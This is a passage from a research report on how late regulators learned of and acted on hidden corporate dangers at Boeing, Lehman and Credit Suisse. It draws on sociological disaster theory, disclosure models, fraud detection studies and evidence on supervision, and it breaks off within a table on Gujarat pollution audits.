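The table puts the cases on one timeline. Lehman has two columns because the SEC never heard of Repo 105 but knew the firm was breaking its own risk limits. A question mark follows each uncertain date.

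| | MCAS at Boeing | Repo 105 at Lehman | Risk limits at Lehman | Archegos at Credit Suisse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t1: someone in the firm recognises the danger | June 2016 (?), or November 2012 for the weaker version | March 2008 or earlier (?) | May 2007 | September 2020, or April 2020 at the earliest (?) |
| t2: senior managers know | No clear date (?) | March 2008 or earlier (?) | May 2007 | September 2020 in the investment bank, 24 March 2021 for the group's chief risk officer |
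| t3: the regulator holds a record | 2016, of the redesign only (?) | None found before the bankruptcy | October 2007 or earlier (?) | 2020, in partial European swap reports |
| t4: the responsible officials understand | November to December 2018 (?) | After the bankruptcy of 15 September 2008 | October 2007 | After the default of 26 March 2021 (?) |
| t5: binding action | 13 March 2019 | None | None | July 2023 |
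| Knowledge lag | About 2.5 years, or 6 years from 2012 | At least 6 months | About 5 months | At least 6 months, or 11 from April 2020 |
| Action lag | About 3 months | None to measure | At least 11 months | Over 2 years, all after the loss |

The knowledge lag for MCAS, Repo 105 and Archegos ended only with a crash, a bankruptcy and a default, respectively. Reports, inspections, auditors and whistleblowers had all failed to end it sooner. The lengths of these lags are therefore hard to compare. If Lehman had survived another year, officials might not have heard of Repo 105 until then. Routine reporting did keep the SEC informed about Lehman's risk limits, but the SEC then took no action that was binding on the firm.

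A second table lists eight possible causes and where each was present.

| Cause | Boeing | Lehman | Credit Suisse and Archegos |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger grew after someone accepted it | Present | Present | Present |
| Reporting categories left it out | Partly | Present | Present |
| Agencies or units each knew only a part | Present | Present for liquidity, absent for Repo 105 | Present |
| The firm paid the checker | Present | Present, with less effect | Absent |
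| The regulator received only what it asked for | Present | Present | Unknown |
| Repeated breaches came to seem normal | Doubtful | Present for risk limits | Present |
| The firm deceived | Disputed | Disputed | Present at Archegos |
| The regulator knew and waited | Only after the first crash | Present for risk limits and liquidity, absent for Repo 105 | Only for general weaknesses |

### Dangers that build up unnoticed

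Sociologists had described several of these causes decades earlier. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), Barry Turner used the public inquiries into three disasters to study how organisations miss the warning signs. He developed the argument in his book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978), which the retrospective *Barry Turner* quotes at length.

In Turner's account, the situation before a disaster seems normal at first, and people take precautions that fit their shared beliefs about hazards. During an "incubation period", events that contradict those beliefs pile up, but people overlook or misread them. Then an incident brings the hidden problems together and the disaster begins. After the rescue work, people revise their beliefs, often with the help of a public inquiry. Turner thought that one person's error could rarely cause a disaster on its own in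 an area that had seemed secure. The error also needed time, and the resources of a large organisation to spread it.

Turner gave four groups of reasons why people miss what is building up:

- They hold rigid beliefs, brush aside complaints from outsiders, or concentrate on a "decoy", a visible problem that distracts them from a bigger one.
- They have trouble handling information in a complicated situation.
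- Their precautions are out of date, or they do not know the rules.
- They are reluctant to fear the worst, so they play down a danger as it emerges.

Decoys fit two of the cases well. The FAA concentrated on the MAX's engines and landing gear, and the officials at Lehman watched its cash. Both were sensible things to look at, so it was hard to recognize them as decoys at the time. Out-of-date precautions fit Archegos, because American disclosure rules covered shares but not swaps that had the same effect.

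The incubation period also helps explain why growth was so dangerous. In each case somebody had once judged the danger acceptable and did not revise that judgment when the facts changed. The FAA's engineers still had Boeing's description of an earlier, weaker MCAS. Ernst & Young had accepted Lehman's written policy on Repo 105 and did not check how fast its use was growing. Credit Suisse kept the low margin it had set when Archegos's portfolio was better balanced. The regulator held the outdated judgment only in the Boeing case, because the regulators of Lehman and Credit Suisse had not heard of the danger even when it was smaller.

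Turner added that powerful groups can decide which hazards an organisation recognises. Boeing's naming of MCAS and Lehman's booking of loans as sales both look like examples, since each company picked a category that affected how closely outsiders looked. The category mattered less at Boeing, because the FAA could have used its existing procedure for unusual features on MCAS. Archegos had no such influence, but it took advantage of exemptions for family offices and swaps that officials and lawmakers had written.

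Turner's theory is much more useful for explaining knowledge lags than action lags, because his incubation period includes only events that people failed to notice or misunderstood. If the only failure was a poor response to a recognised warning, he was more inclined to call the result an accident than a disaster. From the regulators' side, MCAS and Repo 105 fit his definition of incubation, but Lehman's breaches of its risk limits do not, because SEC staff had the figures and understood them.

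He also warned against judging decision-makers too harshly in hindsight, and noted that inquiries turn a messy problem into a tidy one. A table of eight causes does the same, because nobody at the FAA in 2016 had a list with "the danger grew after someone accepted it" at the top. Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, pointed out that inquiries examine only the systems that failed, so firms that never had a disaster may share many of these causes.

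### How an organisation's structure hides information

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the booster rockets, had warned that the cold could damage the rubber seals between the boosters' segments. They had advised against launching below 53°F, and it was 36°F at lift-off, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. The usual explanation was that managers, worried about the schedule, had knowingly broken the rules on reporting safety concerns to their superiors.

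The sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected this explanation in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* (1998), after studying NASA's records. She found that the managers had followed NASA's procedures, and concluded that the disaster was a mistake and not misconduct. Nobody outside the group working on the boosters had stepped in during the preceding years, and she attributed this to "structural secrecy". By this she meant that the structure of organisations, and of their relations with regulators, makes it hard to know what is happening inside them, even when nobody is trying to hide anything.

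Structural secrecy arises because people in one part of a large organisation see little of the work done in other parts, specialists use language that outsiders cannot follow, and summaries leave things out. Rules that require people to share information can make the problem worse by producing more paperwork than anyone has time to read.

NASA had tried to prevent this by making the group responsible for each component defend its risk assessment before every launch, under aggressive questioning from people outside the group. There were also safety panels inside and outside the agency. But the shuttle had 60 million parts, and the reviewers depended on briefings from the engineers who did the work. Vaughan writes that they "could only challenge what was presented to them". They could find flaws in an argument, but they had no evidence of their own to question its assumptions.

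Structural secrecy explains why knowledge was split in the three cases better than concealment does. Nobody seems to have stopped the FAA's test pilots from telling its engineers about the redesigned MCAS, but the pilots worked in another office and did a different job. Similar divisions separated the SEC from the New York Fed, and Credit Suisse's risk staff in New York from their colleagues in London.

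Better sharing between agencies would not have exposed Repo 105, because no agency knew about it. In the Archegos case, combining the British and European records could have produced a good picture, but only if someone had decided to look.

Vaughan's research also bears on who pays the checker. Payment clearly mattered at Boeing, where many of the employees who acted for the FAA reported undue pressure. Lehman paid Ernst & Young, which heard about the $50 billion and did not pursue it. But nobody on Credit Suisse's payroll was certifying anything for a regulator, and the SEC's monitors at Lehman, who drew government salaries, also missed Repo 105. Independent checkers who rely on the firm for their facts can still miss a great deal, so changing who pays them would solve only part of the problem.

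The same dependence limits a regulator that gets only what it asks for. Lehman is the clearest example, and Boeing's silence about the 2012 simulator test is another. There is too little evidence to judge the Credit Suisse case, because the bank's regulators have not published what they asked it before Archegos defaulted.

### When breaches come to seem normal

Vaughan is best known for a second idea from the same research, the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept signs of danger that would once have alarmed them.

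The shuttle's boosters often came back damaged. Each time, the engineers first treated the damage as an increased risk. Then they analysed it, found a cause that seemed particular to that flight, fixed it, and reclassified the risk as acceptable. They judged the next problem against this new standard, so they came to accept more and more damage. This did not feel reckless to them because they expected a reusable craft with a new design to need repairs, and most flights showed no damage. Vaughan argues that the signal would have been much clearer if the damage had appeared all at once or on every flight. The engineers also followed every procedure, which reassured them that their conclusions were right.

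The pattern can return even after a famous disaster. Falling foam had struck the shuttle for years before a piece fatally damaged *Columbia* in 2003. Vaughan recalls that a few days after the accident, the programme's manager held up a similar piece and doubted that foam was the cause, saying, "We were comfortable with it."

Credit Suisse resembles NASA in that it relaxed its standards as Archegos kept breaking them. But NASA's engineers believed their own analysis, whereas several of the bank's risk staff thought the exposure was unacceptable and kept saying so. Their colleagues kept putting off a decision that might lose the client. This is closer to tolerating a known breach than to no longer seeing it as one.

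Lehman's managers also raised its limits when it exceeded them, and they did so knowingly. The SEC's staff may be a better example of normalization than the managers, because they received monthly figures on whether Lehman was keeping to its limits and never forced it to. The idea fits Boeing poorly, because before the first crash there was no series of failures in service for anyone to get used to. Several internal documents did repeat the alarming simulator result, and the repetition may have made the matter seem settled.

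Vaughan contrasts her account with the "amoral calculator", a manager who breaks a rule whenever the expected gain is larger than the expected penalty. Regulators who rely on punishment assume that managers think like this. She considers the evidence for this assumption weak, and cites Peter Grabosky's study of 17 cases of misconduct in public bodies, only two of which showed a careful weighing of costs and benefits.

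Public bodies do not earn profits, so the study is a poor guide to investment banks. Lehman's use of Repo 105 fits the idea of the amoral calculator rather well, because the bank paid extra for these deals, apparently only to make its leverage look lower. A credible threat of punishment might have changed Lehman's behaviour, but it would have done little at NASA, where people thought they were obeying the rules.

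### Deception and waiting

The cases differ most on deception. Hwang's fraud conviction, which he has appealed, concerned lies to bankers, not regulators. Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived FAA officials, but a jury acquitted the only one who stood trial. Valukas judged that Lehman had misled investors. It seems to have answered the regulators' questions, though one answer left them with a false impression.

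Deception therefore cannot be the main explanation for all three delays, and a long delay may not require it. If the FAA's offices had talked to each other, or the SEC had asked about off-balance-sheet deals, officials could probably have learned of both dangers without catching anyone in a lie.

Unlike the other causes, waiting lengthens only the action lag. Officials at the SEC and the FAA had the information, so neither Turner's account nor Vaughan's structural secrecy explains why they waited. Thin data, doubts about their legal powers and fear of starting a panic explain it better.

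### Why silence need not alarm a regulator

The firms' silence did not make officials suspicious, which may seem odd. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published versions of an argument that it should have. They showed that a firm gains nothing by keeping quiet if it cannot lie.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman 1981) gives the example of a merchant selling boxes that can hold up to 100 apples. Customers know that the merchant has counted the apples and that any claim on the label must be true. If a box has no label, they should assume it is empty, because a merchant with even three apples would have earned more by saying so. For the same reason, they should take a label promising at least six apples to mean exactly six, so the merchant does best to print the true number.

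*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom 1981) gives a regulated firm and its regulator as another example. Suppose firms' products have safety scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, with 1 the safest. Every firm knows its own score and wants the regulator to believe it is as high as possible. If all the firms stay silent, the regulator can only assume the average, 0.5, so any firm above 0.5 gains by disclosing its score. The firms still silent then average 0.25, so every firm above 0.25 discloses too. This continues until only a firm with a score of 0 has no reason to disclose. Almost every firm therefore discloses, and the regulator can assume that a silent firm has the lowest score.

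Firms do not behave like this. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold facts that would move the share price but leave the company's future earnings unchanged. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of teaching slides from Stanford University, explains the mechanism for which Dye's paper is best known. Managers sometimes have no information and cannot prove that they have none. The audience cannot tell them from managers who are withholding bad news, so a manager with bad news can stay silent without revealing it.

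The effect can be calculated for the safety scores. Let *p* be the probability that a firm knows its own score. Informed firms above some cutoff *x* speak, and those below it stay silent. A firm exactly at the cutoff must do equally well either way, so *x* must equal the score that the regulator expects from a silent firm:

x = [(1 − p) × ½ + p × x × (x ÷ 2)] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × x]

The bottom of the fraction is the share of all firms that are silent. It consists of the uninformed firms, 1 − p, and the informed firms below the cutoff, p × x. The top multiplies each group by its average score, which is ½ for the uninformed firms and x ÷ 2 for those hiding bad news. Rearranging gives

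p × x² + 2(1 − p) × x − (1 − p) = 0

and the positive solution is

x = √(1 − p) ÷ [1 + √(1 − p)]

For 100 firms, this gives the following results:

| Chance that a firm is informed, p | Cutoff, x | Firms with nothing to report | Firms hiding bad news | Firms that disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 50 | 21 | 29 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 | 10 | 22 | 68 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 1 | 9 | 90 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

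When half of firms are informed, the regulator should expect a silent firm to score 0.41. That is only a little worse than the 0.5 it would expect from a firm picked at random, so silence gives it little cause for alarm. A silent firm with a score of 0.05 gets the same estimate of 0.41, so it benefits from staying silent. The regulator's reasoning is sound, because its estimate is right on average, but it cannot tell the dangerous firm from the ignorant ones.

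As *p* rises, silence becomes more suspicious and each informed firm is less likely to hide its score. But slightly more firms hide their scores when *p* is 0.9 than when it is 0.5, because more of them have something to hide. Hiding becomes rare only when the regulator is nearly certain that firms know their own scores.

The officials who oversaw Boeing did not know that the 2012 simulator test had happened, so they could infer nothing from the company's silence about it. If they had known, they could have asked why nobody had sent them the result.

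Two variations on the model also fit the cases. One adds a cost of disclosure, an idea that Smith traces to papers by Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia in the early 1980s. If every firm knows its score but disclosure costs 0.1 on the same scale, firms that score below 0.2 stay silent. Boeing's staff expected more certification work and training if they called MCAS a new function. The company would have borne that cost even if the software had been safe.

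In the other variation, which Milgrom analysed, the audience can absorb only a limited number of facts, so the informed side reports the most favourable ones. A sceptical audience can allow for this by assuming that any fact it has not heard is no better than the least favourable one it has heard. The FAA's small office for Boeing could absorb very little of what the company knew, and it did not assume the worst about the rest.

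All these models assume that firms tell the truth when they speak. Archegos clearly did not, since it gave Credit Suisse false information about its finances when the bank was pressing for collateral. Boeing did not either, if its admission about the two pilots is accurate. Nor did Lehman, if misleading accounts count as a false statement. When firms lie, a regulator has to verify what they say and cannot rely on drawing the right conclusion from their silence.

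The models also assume that the audience knows what the firm might be silent about. Grossman's customers know that the boxes contain apples, but the SEC's monitors had apparently never considered that Lehman might be booking loans as sales, so they could infer nothing from Lehman's silence about it. Each model treats the firm as one person who either has the information or does not, whereas at Boeing different employees knew different parts of the danger.

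Some evidence also counts against the models from the other direction. Smith cites research by Jeremy Bertomeu, Iván Marinovic and Paul Ma showing that companies publish unfavourable forecasts of their own earnings more often than such models can explain. Managers may want a reputation for candour, or may fear lawsuits if they keep quiet. The models show how a firm can stay silent without alarming a sensible regulator, but they don't reliably predict how many firms will do so.

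## How often do regulators discover what firms hide, and how long does it take?

The Boeing, Lehman and Archegos cases cannot show how often regulators learn late, because investigators reconstructed them only after each had ended badly. If firms recognised 1,000 serious dangers in a year and officials heard of 990 in time, inquiries would follow the other ten. Readers of those inquiries would see a regulator who learned late every time, just as they would if officials had missed 900.

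Larger samples partly overcome this problem. They suggest that a public regulator is seldom the first to expose a corporate fraud, and that most frauds are never discovered. The evidence on safety hazards is more limited. It shows that many reports reach regulators late, but not how many dangers companies never report.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (2010), the economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits brought under federal securities law. Law firms file these suits almost automatically when a share price drops, so the list probably missed few important frauds but included many weak claims. Dyck and colleagues kept only domestic companies with at least $750 million in assets, and dropped suits that judges had dismissed or that companies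 had settled for less than $3 million. After further checks, they had 216 cases. These are alleged frauds, because companies almost always settle without admitting anything.

For each case, the economists read about 800 news articles to find out who set off the events that exposed the fraud. This was not always the person the press called the whistleblower. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee who became famous. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, have good reason to stay hidden, so the economists credited them with a case if bets against the company had risen unusually far in the three months before the news broke.

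In about 30 percent of cases the company itself revealed the fraud, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. That left 152 cases:

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | About 14% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| The press | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| The SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
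| Law firms | 3% |
| Others | About 5% |

Industry regulators oversee fields other than financial markets, such as drugs or energy. They and the SEC together exposed a fifth of these 152 frauds, or about 14 percent of all 216. The SEC alone exposed about 7 percent of the 152, or about 5 percent of the 216. It did no better on the biggest cases. When Dyck and colleagues weighted the 152 cases by the size of the fines and settlements, the SEC's share fell to 6 percent and the press's rose to 24 percent.

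Their explanation is that some people can get information much more easily than others. An employee may come across a fraud while doing their job, whereas an SEC official has to search for it among thousands of companies. The count is a little unfair to officials, though, because it credits only whoever triggered the exposure. An agency that was already quietly investigating when a newspaper broke the story would get no credit. The count may also be unfair to employees, since some could have secretly tipped off the journalist.

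### What makes employees speak up

Employees who expose fraud often suffer for it. In 45 percent of the cases that employees exposed, they did not give their names. In 82 percent of the cases where they did, an employee claimed to have been fired, pushed into quitting or given significantly different responsibilities as a result. Many said they would not expose fraud again.

Some had a legal reason to come forward, because they risked liability for taking part in the fraud. Others stood to make a lot of money under the False Claims Act, which lets a person who reports a fraud against the US government receive 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers. The successful claimants in the sample collected $46.7 million on average. In health care, where companies get much of their revenue from the government, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds, compared with 14 percent in other industries.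 The gap remained after Dyck and colleagues allowed for other differences between industries. This is good evidence that rewards encourage employees to report fraud, although a false bill to the government may also be easier for an ordinary employee to recognise than a misleading balance sheet.

They found no sign that the legal protection Congress gave whistleblowers in 2002 had made any difference. But their sample ended in 2004, so the law had little time to work.

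Auditors have weaker incentives to expose fraud than one might expect. Half of those who exposed a client's fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with roughly 15 percent of auditors whose client's fraud came out some other way. They did not clearly make up for the lost business by winning new clients. Still, auditors' share of discoveries rose from 6 percent to 24 percent after a new auditing standard in October 2002 gave them more responsibility for finding fraud. The standard probably explains only part of the increase, because the recent collapse of Enron's auditor also gave other auditors reason to be careful.

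These figures cover only warnings that worked. They would not include Matthew Lee's warning at Lehman, which exposed nothing before the bankruptcy. They also leave out employees who kept quiet because they expected to suffer, so speaking up is probably even less attractive than the figures suggest.

### How much fraud nobody finds

The same economists used the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, to estimate how much fraud stays hidden. Andersen audited about a fifth of large listed American companies in 2001. When the Enron scandal broke late that year, all of Andersen's clients came under suspicion and had to find new auditors. The new auditors were afraid of missing another fraud like Enron's, and journalists and short sellers also hoped to find fraud at these companies.

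Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud*, treated this as a natural experiment, an event that happens to separate similar groups much as a researcher might have done on purpose. Imagine two groups of 100 companies, each with nine frauds. Ordinary scrutiny exposes three frauds in one group, and intense scrutiny exposes all nine in the other. Dividing three by nine shows that ordinary scrutiny catches a third of frauds. In general:

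share of fraud detected in normal times = rate of exposed fraud at other companies ÷ rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients

The real groups were 353 former Andersen clients and 2,404 other companies. The economists counted only misconduct that had begun before the end of November 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Nobody had expected Andersen to collapse, so the prospect could not have deterred this misconduct. They ran the calculation for four kinds:

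| Kind of misconduct | Cases | Estimated share detected |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that came to light through an auditor | 21 | 29% |
| Corrections to published accounts, leaving out clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Shareholder lawsuits alleging securities fraud | 63 | 47% |
| SEC enforcement over accounting or auditing | 59 | 52% |

The paper's best estimate is 33 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 24 to 45 percent. It combines the top two rows because new auditors were best placed to find those kinds of problems. In an average year between 1998 and 2005, about 3.4 percent of large companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. Dividing this by 0.33 gives the paper's main result, that about 10 percent of large listed companies commit securities fraud in any given year.

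The method works only if Andersen's clients were no more fraudulent than other companies. On eight measures covering 1998 to 2000, Dyck and colleagues found no sign that they were more fraudulent. Four of these measures count only misconduct that was caught, so they could understate fraud among Andersen's clients if Andersen was unusually likely to overlook it. The other four score a company's accounts for patterns typical of manipulation, and Andersen's clients looked no worse on those. The two groups also had similar rates of exposed misconduct between 2004 and 2006, after the extra scrutiny had faded.

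The method also assumes that the scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients. This is almost certainly false, and missing some frauds would make the estimated share detected too high. If the scrutiny in the example had exposed only six of the nine frauds, the calculation would give three divided by six, or a half, when the true share is still a third. The economists therefore regard their estimate as an upper limit on the share of fraud that people detect. The opposite error is possible if nervous auditors and eager lawyers treated borderline accounting as misconduct, which would make hidden fraud look more common than it was.

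The 10 percent figure also depends on applying a detection rate for accounting problems to securities fraud in general. Using the 47 percent from the shareholder lawsuits instead would give about 7 percent.

Combining the two studies gives a rough estimate of how often regulators discover fraud. If between a third and a half of frauds come to light, and the SEC is the first to expose about 5 percent of those, then it is the first to expose about 2 percent of all frauds. For all public regulators together, the figure is about 5 to 7 percent. The studies measured different things, so these numbers could easily be off. But even if the true figure for all regulators were three times as high, about four in five frauds would still either stay hidden or be exposed first by someone else.

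### How long frauds last

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners surveys its members every two years about frauds that people commit against their own employers. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases that examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median fraud had lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. Victims caught a third within six months, but 5 percent lasted more than five years. The median was 18 months in the 2016 edition and has stayed at 12 since 2022.

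Frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months, compared with 8 months for frauds by ordinary employees. Falsified financial statements, the category closest to Repo 105, lasted a median of 24 months, though they made up only 6 percent of cases.

Tips uncovered 43 percent of the frauds, and more than half of the tips came from employees. Only about 2 percent came to light because law enforcement notified the victim, and those frauds had lasted a median of 24 months. They may have lasted that long because the police mostly find frauds that every other check has missed, rather than because the police are slow.

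Each examiner described the largest case they had recently investigated, and had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. The survey therefore leaves out unsolved frauds and many small ones. It also leaves out frauds still going on, so 12 months is probably too low an estimate for fraud in general.

The survey is an even weaker guide to how long regulators take to learn of a problem. The employer is the victim in these cases, and ACFE measures a fraud's duration only until it is detected, often before any public authority has heard of it. Employers referred 54 percent of the cases to law enforcement, down from 69 percent in the 2008 edition. Among those that did not, 35 percent gave fear of bad publicity as a reason. Companies have even more reason to keep quiet about dangers they created themselves.

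### Late reports of safety hazards

No equivalent of the Andersen experiment exists for safety hazards, so nobody has a comparable estimate of how many defects stay hidden. Researchers have measured how late some reports are, mainly for medical devices and cars.

American law gives medical device manufacturers 30 days to tell the FDA after learning that a device has malfunctioned or may have contributed to a death or serious injury. *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers* (Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues, 2025) examined 4.4 million reports that the FDA received between September 2019 and December 2022. Manufacturers filed 71 percent of them on time and 13.5 percent late, including 9.1 percent that took more than 180 days. The rest had missing or invalid dates. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*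 counts over 1.2 million reports as late, but more than half of those are the reports without usable dates.

Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports, so most companies seem able to meet the deadline. Among reports with valid dates, 22.4 percent of those about high-risk devices were late, compared with 6.9 percent of those about low-risk devices. The researchers relied on dates the manufacturers gave and could not tell why the manufacturers were late.

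They also could not count reports that manufacturers never sent. Philips recalled more than 15 million sleep apnea machines and ventilators in 2021 because foam inside them was breaking down. Journalists later found that Philips had accumulated thousands of problem reports before notifying the FDA, according to MedTech Dive. Even a report that arrives on time may go unread, since the FDA was receiving more than 3,600 a day.

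Carmakers must file a recall within five business days of when they knew, or should have known, about a safety defect, as the law firm Honigman explains in *Part I Navigating NHTSA*. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which enforces this rule, also gets complaints directly from drivers. *Unveiling Regulatory Operations* (Damavandi and Astvansh, 2024) points out that these complaints reach the agency immediately, whereas manufacturers' figures on deaths and injuries arrive at least a quarter after the harm.

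The best source on how long carmakers wait is probably *The Recall Decision Exposed*, a data set covering 2,120 recalls by 27 manufacturers between 2009 and 2018. It uses the companies' written accounts to establish when each one became aware of a defect and when it decided on a recall. A senior NHTSA official said the agency did not have this information in a form it could analyse. The FDA makes companies state when they became aware of a defect, but NHTSA does not, according to MotorBiscuit's *Car companies might intentionally report recalls late to help stock prices*. The article also describes Notre Dame research that found about 73 percent of car recalls over 48 years came in clusters. Carmakers may wait for a competitor to go first so that their own recall attracts less attention. But a faulty part from a shared supplier could also produce a cluster, so the pattern alone does not prove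 deliberate delay.

NHTSA's own delays are easier to measure. It must investigate before it can try to force a recall, and it aims to finish a preliminary evaluation in 120 days and the engineering analysis that may follow in a year. A government audit of some investigations from 2018 and 2019 found that preliminary evaluations took an average of 617 days and engineering analyses 1,001, according to Insurance Journal's *Report Says NHTSA Fails to Meet Internal Timelines in Defect Probes* (2023). An investigation that took the average time at both stages would last almost four and a half years, and the agency would be aware of a possible defect throughout.

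### What the larger samples leave out

None of these figures measures the full knowledge lag. The period ACFE measures usually ends too early, and NHTSA's starts only when the agency opens an investigation. The device study measures the time until a report arrives, but not how long an official then takes to understand it. Adding the figures together would not help, because they cover different industries and kinds of wrongdoing.

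The larger samples make it hard to dismiss the three cases as freak events. Late reports are common, and outsiders and employees expose far more fraud than the SEC does. But like the three cases, most of these samples include only what eventually came to light. The Andersen study accounts for hidden frauds, but only by estimating them, since nobody has observed them.

Regulators' successes are missing for a different reason. Dyck and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see frauds stopped before the public heard of them, or frauds prevented by the fear of getting caught. If a bank examiner notices a misleading entry and the bank corrects it that week, there is no lawsuit to count and probably no news article.

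NHTSA is a partial exception, because it publishes documents even on investigations that do not end in a recall. Damavandi and Astvansh collected these documents for 577 investigations that the agency closed between 2009 and 2021. The documents are not enough to judge how well NHTSA performs, because when an investigation ends without a recall, the car may be safe or the agency may have missed a real defect.

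## Does closer supervision make regulators learn or act sooner?

Closer supervision probably helps regulators learn of dangers sooner, but there is much less evidence that it makes them act sooner. Banks that get more attention from supervisors take fewer risks, and when one American district lost nearly all its supervisors in 1983, the savings banks there became much riskier. Yet Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 with 31 of the Federal Reserve's formal criticisms unresolved, some of them about the weaknesses that brought it down.

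### Inspectors at power plants and teams at banks

The US government began stationing inspectors at nuclear power plants in June 1974, in a trial by the agency that preceded the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC expanded the practice quickly after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and by 1981 it had inspectors at every operating plant, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. Each site has at least two of these resident inspectors, who work there full time and have their own office (the NRC's *Resident Inspector*).

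Under federal rules, plant owners must give Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) staff unfettered access and the equipment they need for an inspection. To keep inspectors from growing too close to the people they watch, the NRC limits them to seven years at one plant, requires them to disclose any earlier relationships with plant staff, and says they should avoid social events that plant employees attend (NRC, 2022). Inspectors also inspect other sites from time to time so they can compare them with their own plant.

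Bank supervisors mostly read documents and ask questions, since a bank has no physical plant like a reactor to inspect. The Federal Reserve assigns a dedicated team to each American bank with more than $100 billion in assets. The very largest banks send in internal reports on their business and risks, at intervals ranging from daily to quarterly. The team meets managers regularly and exchanges information with other agencies. It also takes part in "horizontal" examinations, in which the Federal Reserve asks several banks the same questions and compares their answers. Each bank gets a rating every year. Peter Wills, who argues for supervising AI developers, lists moving supervisors to a different bank at least every five years among the usual safeguards.

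When a team finds a problem, it usually issues a formal finding that tells the bank to fix the problem and normally requires a timetable. More serious findings require "immediate attention". If the bank does not comply, the Fed can restrict its growth or dividends, or fine it. Nearly all of this is confidential until the Fed takes formal enforcement action.

### Banks that got more attention, and banks that lost it

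The effect of supervision is hard to measure because officials spend most of their time on the banks that worry them. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016) got around this by using differences between the Fed's 12 districts, whose boundaries date back to a 1913 law. Each district watches its own largest banks most closely. In 2014 the largest bank in the St Louis district had $26 billion in assets, while the largest in New York had $2.6 trillion. A $20 billion bank would therefore rank near the top in St Louis but far down the list in New York.

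Supervisors' time records from 2006 to 2014 show that roughly the top five banks in each district received more than twice as many hours as their size, complexity and condition would predict. Compared with similar banks that ranked lower in other districts, these banks had 15 to 25 percent fewer bad loans as a share of lending, and their earnings were steadier. They were just as profitable and did not grow noticeably more slowly.

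This comparison excludes the very largest banks, which are the most intensively supervised, because they have no match. Hirtle and her co-authors worked for the New York Fed. They acknowledge that being the biggest bank in a region might make a bank safer for reasons other than closer supervision.

A sudden loss of supervisors gives a cleaner test. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) studies savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and mostly lent for home purchases. In September 1983, the regional office that supervised thrifts in Texas and four nearby states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, chiefly because Dallas was easier to reach. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 quit rather than move, and two field supervisors were left to watch almost 500 thrifts. Later in the decade, people considered three thrifts per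 supervisor the normal maximum.

Thrifts in the district soon moved into riskier property lending. By the end of 1985, the share of their assets in such loans had risen by over 7 percentage points relative to thrifts elsewhere. They also grew faster and used accounting devices to make their capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, look healthier than it was. Kandrac and Schlusche estimate that the loss of supervision caused about 24 extra failures, which cost the deposit insurance fund about $5.4 billion. Similar commercial banks in the area, which had different supervisors, showed no such change, so the local economy is an unlikely explanation.

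This study also has rare evidence on timing. Among thrifts that eventually failed, those in the affected district had about three times the odds of having been below the minimum capital requirement a year earlier, so officials were slower to close them. Part of this delay was probably action lag, because most of the people who quit were supervisors. Thrift supervision at the time divided the work between examiners, who read the books, and supervisors, who decided what to do. But examinations also fell by 28 percent, and many became visits of less than a day, so officials must have known less.

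In early 1986 other districts lent 250 staff for a six-week inspection campaign. For many thrifts it was the first full examination in two or three years. Enforcement actions jumped, staff made more than 500 criminal referrals to the Justice Department, and the extra risk-taking stopped. If some of the problems they found dated back to the last full examination, officials had learned of them two or three years late.

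Otherwise, the bank studies measure risk and failure, not when a supervisor first understood a particular danger. A bank may take fewer risks simply because a supervisor is watching, even if the supervisor never notices anything.

### Auditors who do not depend on the firm

The best evidence on how officials get information comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there that are likely to pollute heavily must submit a yearly audit of their emissions, and each plant chooses and pays its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, run with the state's pollution regulator, that tested a different arrangement on 473 plants.

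They put about half the plants into the new system at random and left the others as they were. In the new system:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random
- a central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the work
- independent engineers repeated 20 percent of the readings, without warning
- in the second year, more accurate auditors earned more

Near the end of the experiment, engineers also rechecked some plants that had stayed in the old system. For airborne particles from boiler chimneys, the auditors' figures there were largely fictional:

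| Particle readings in the old system | Auditors | Independent recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Above the legal limit | 7% | 59% |
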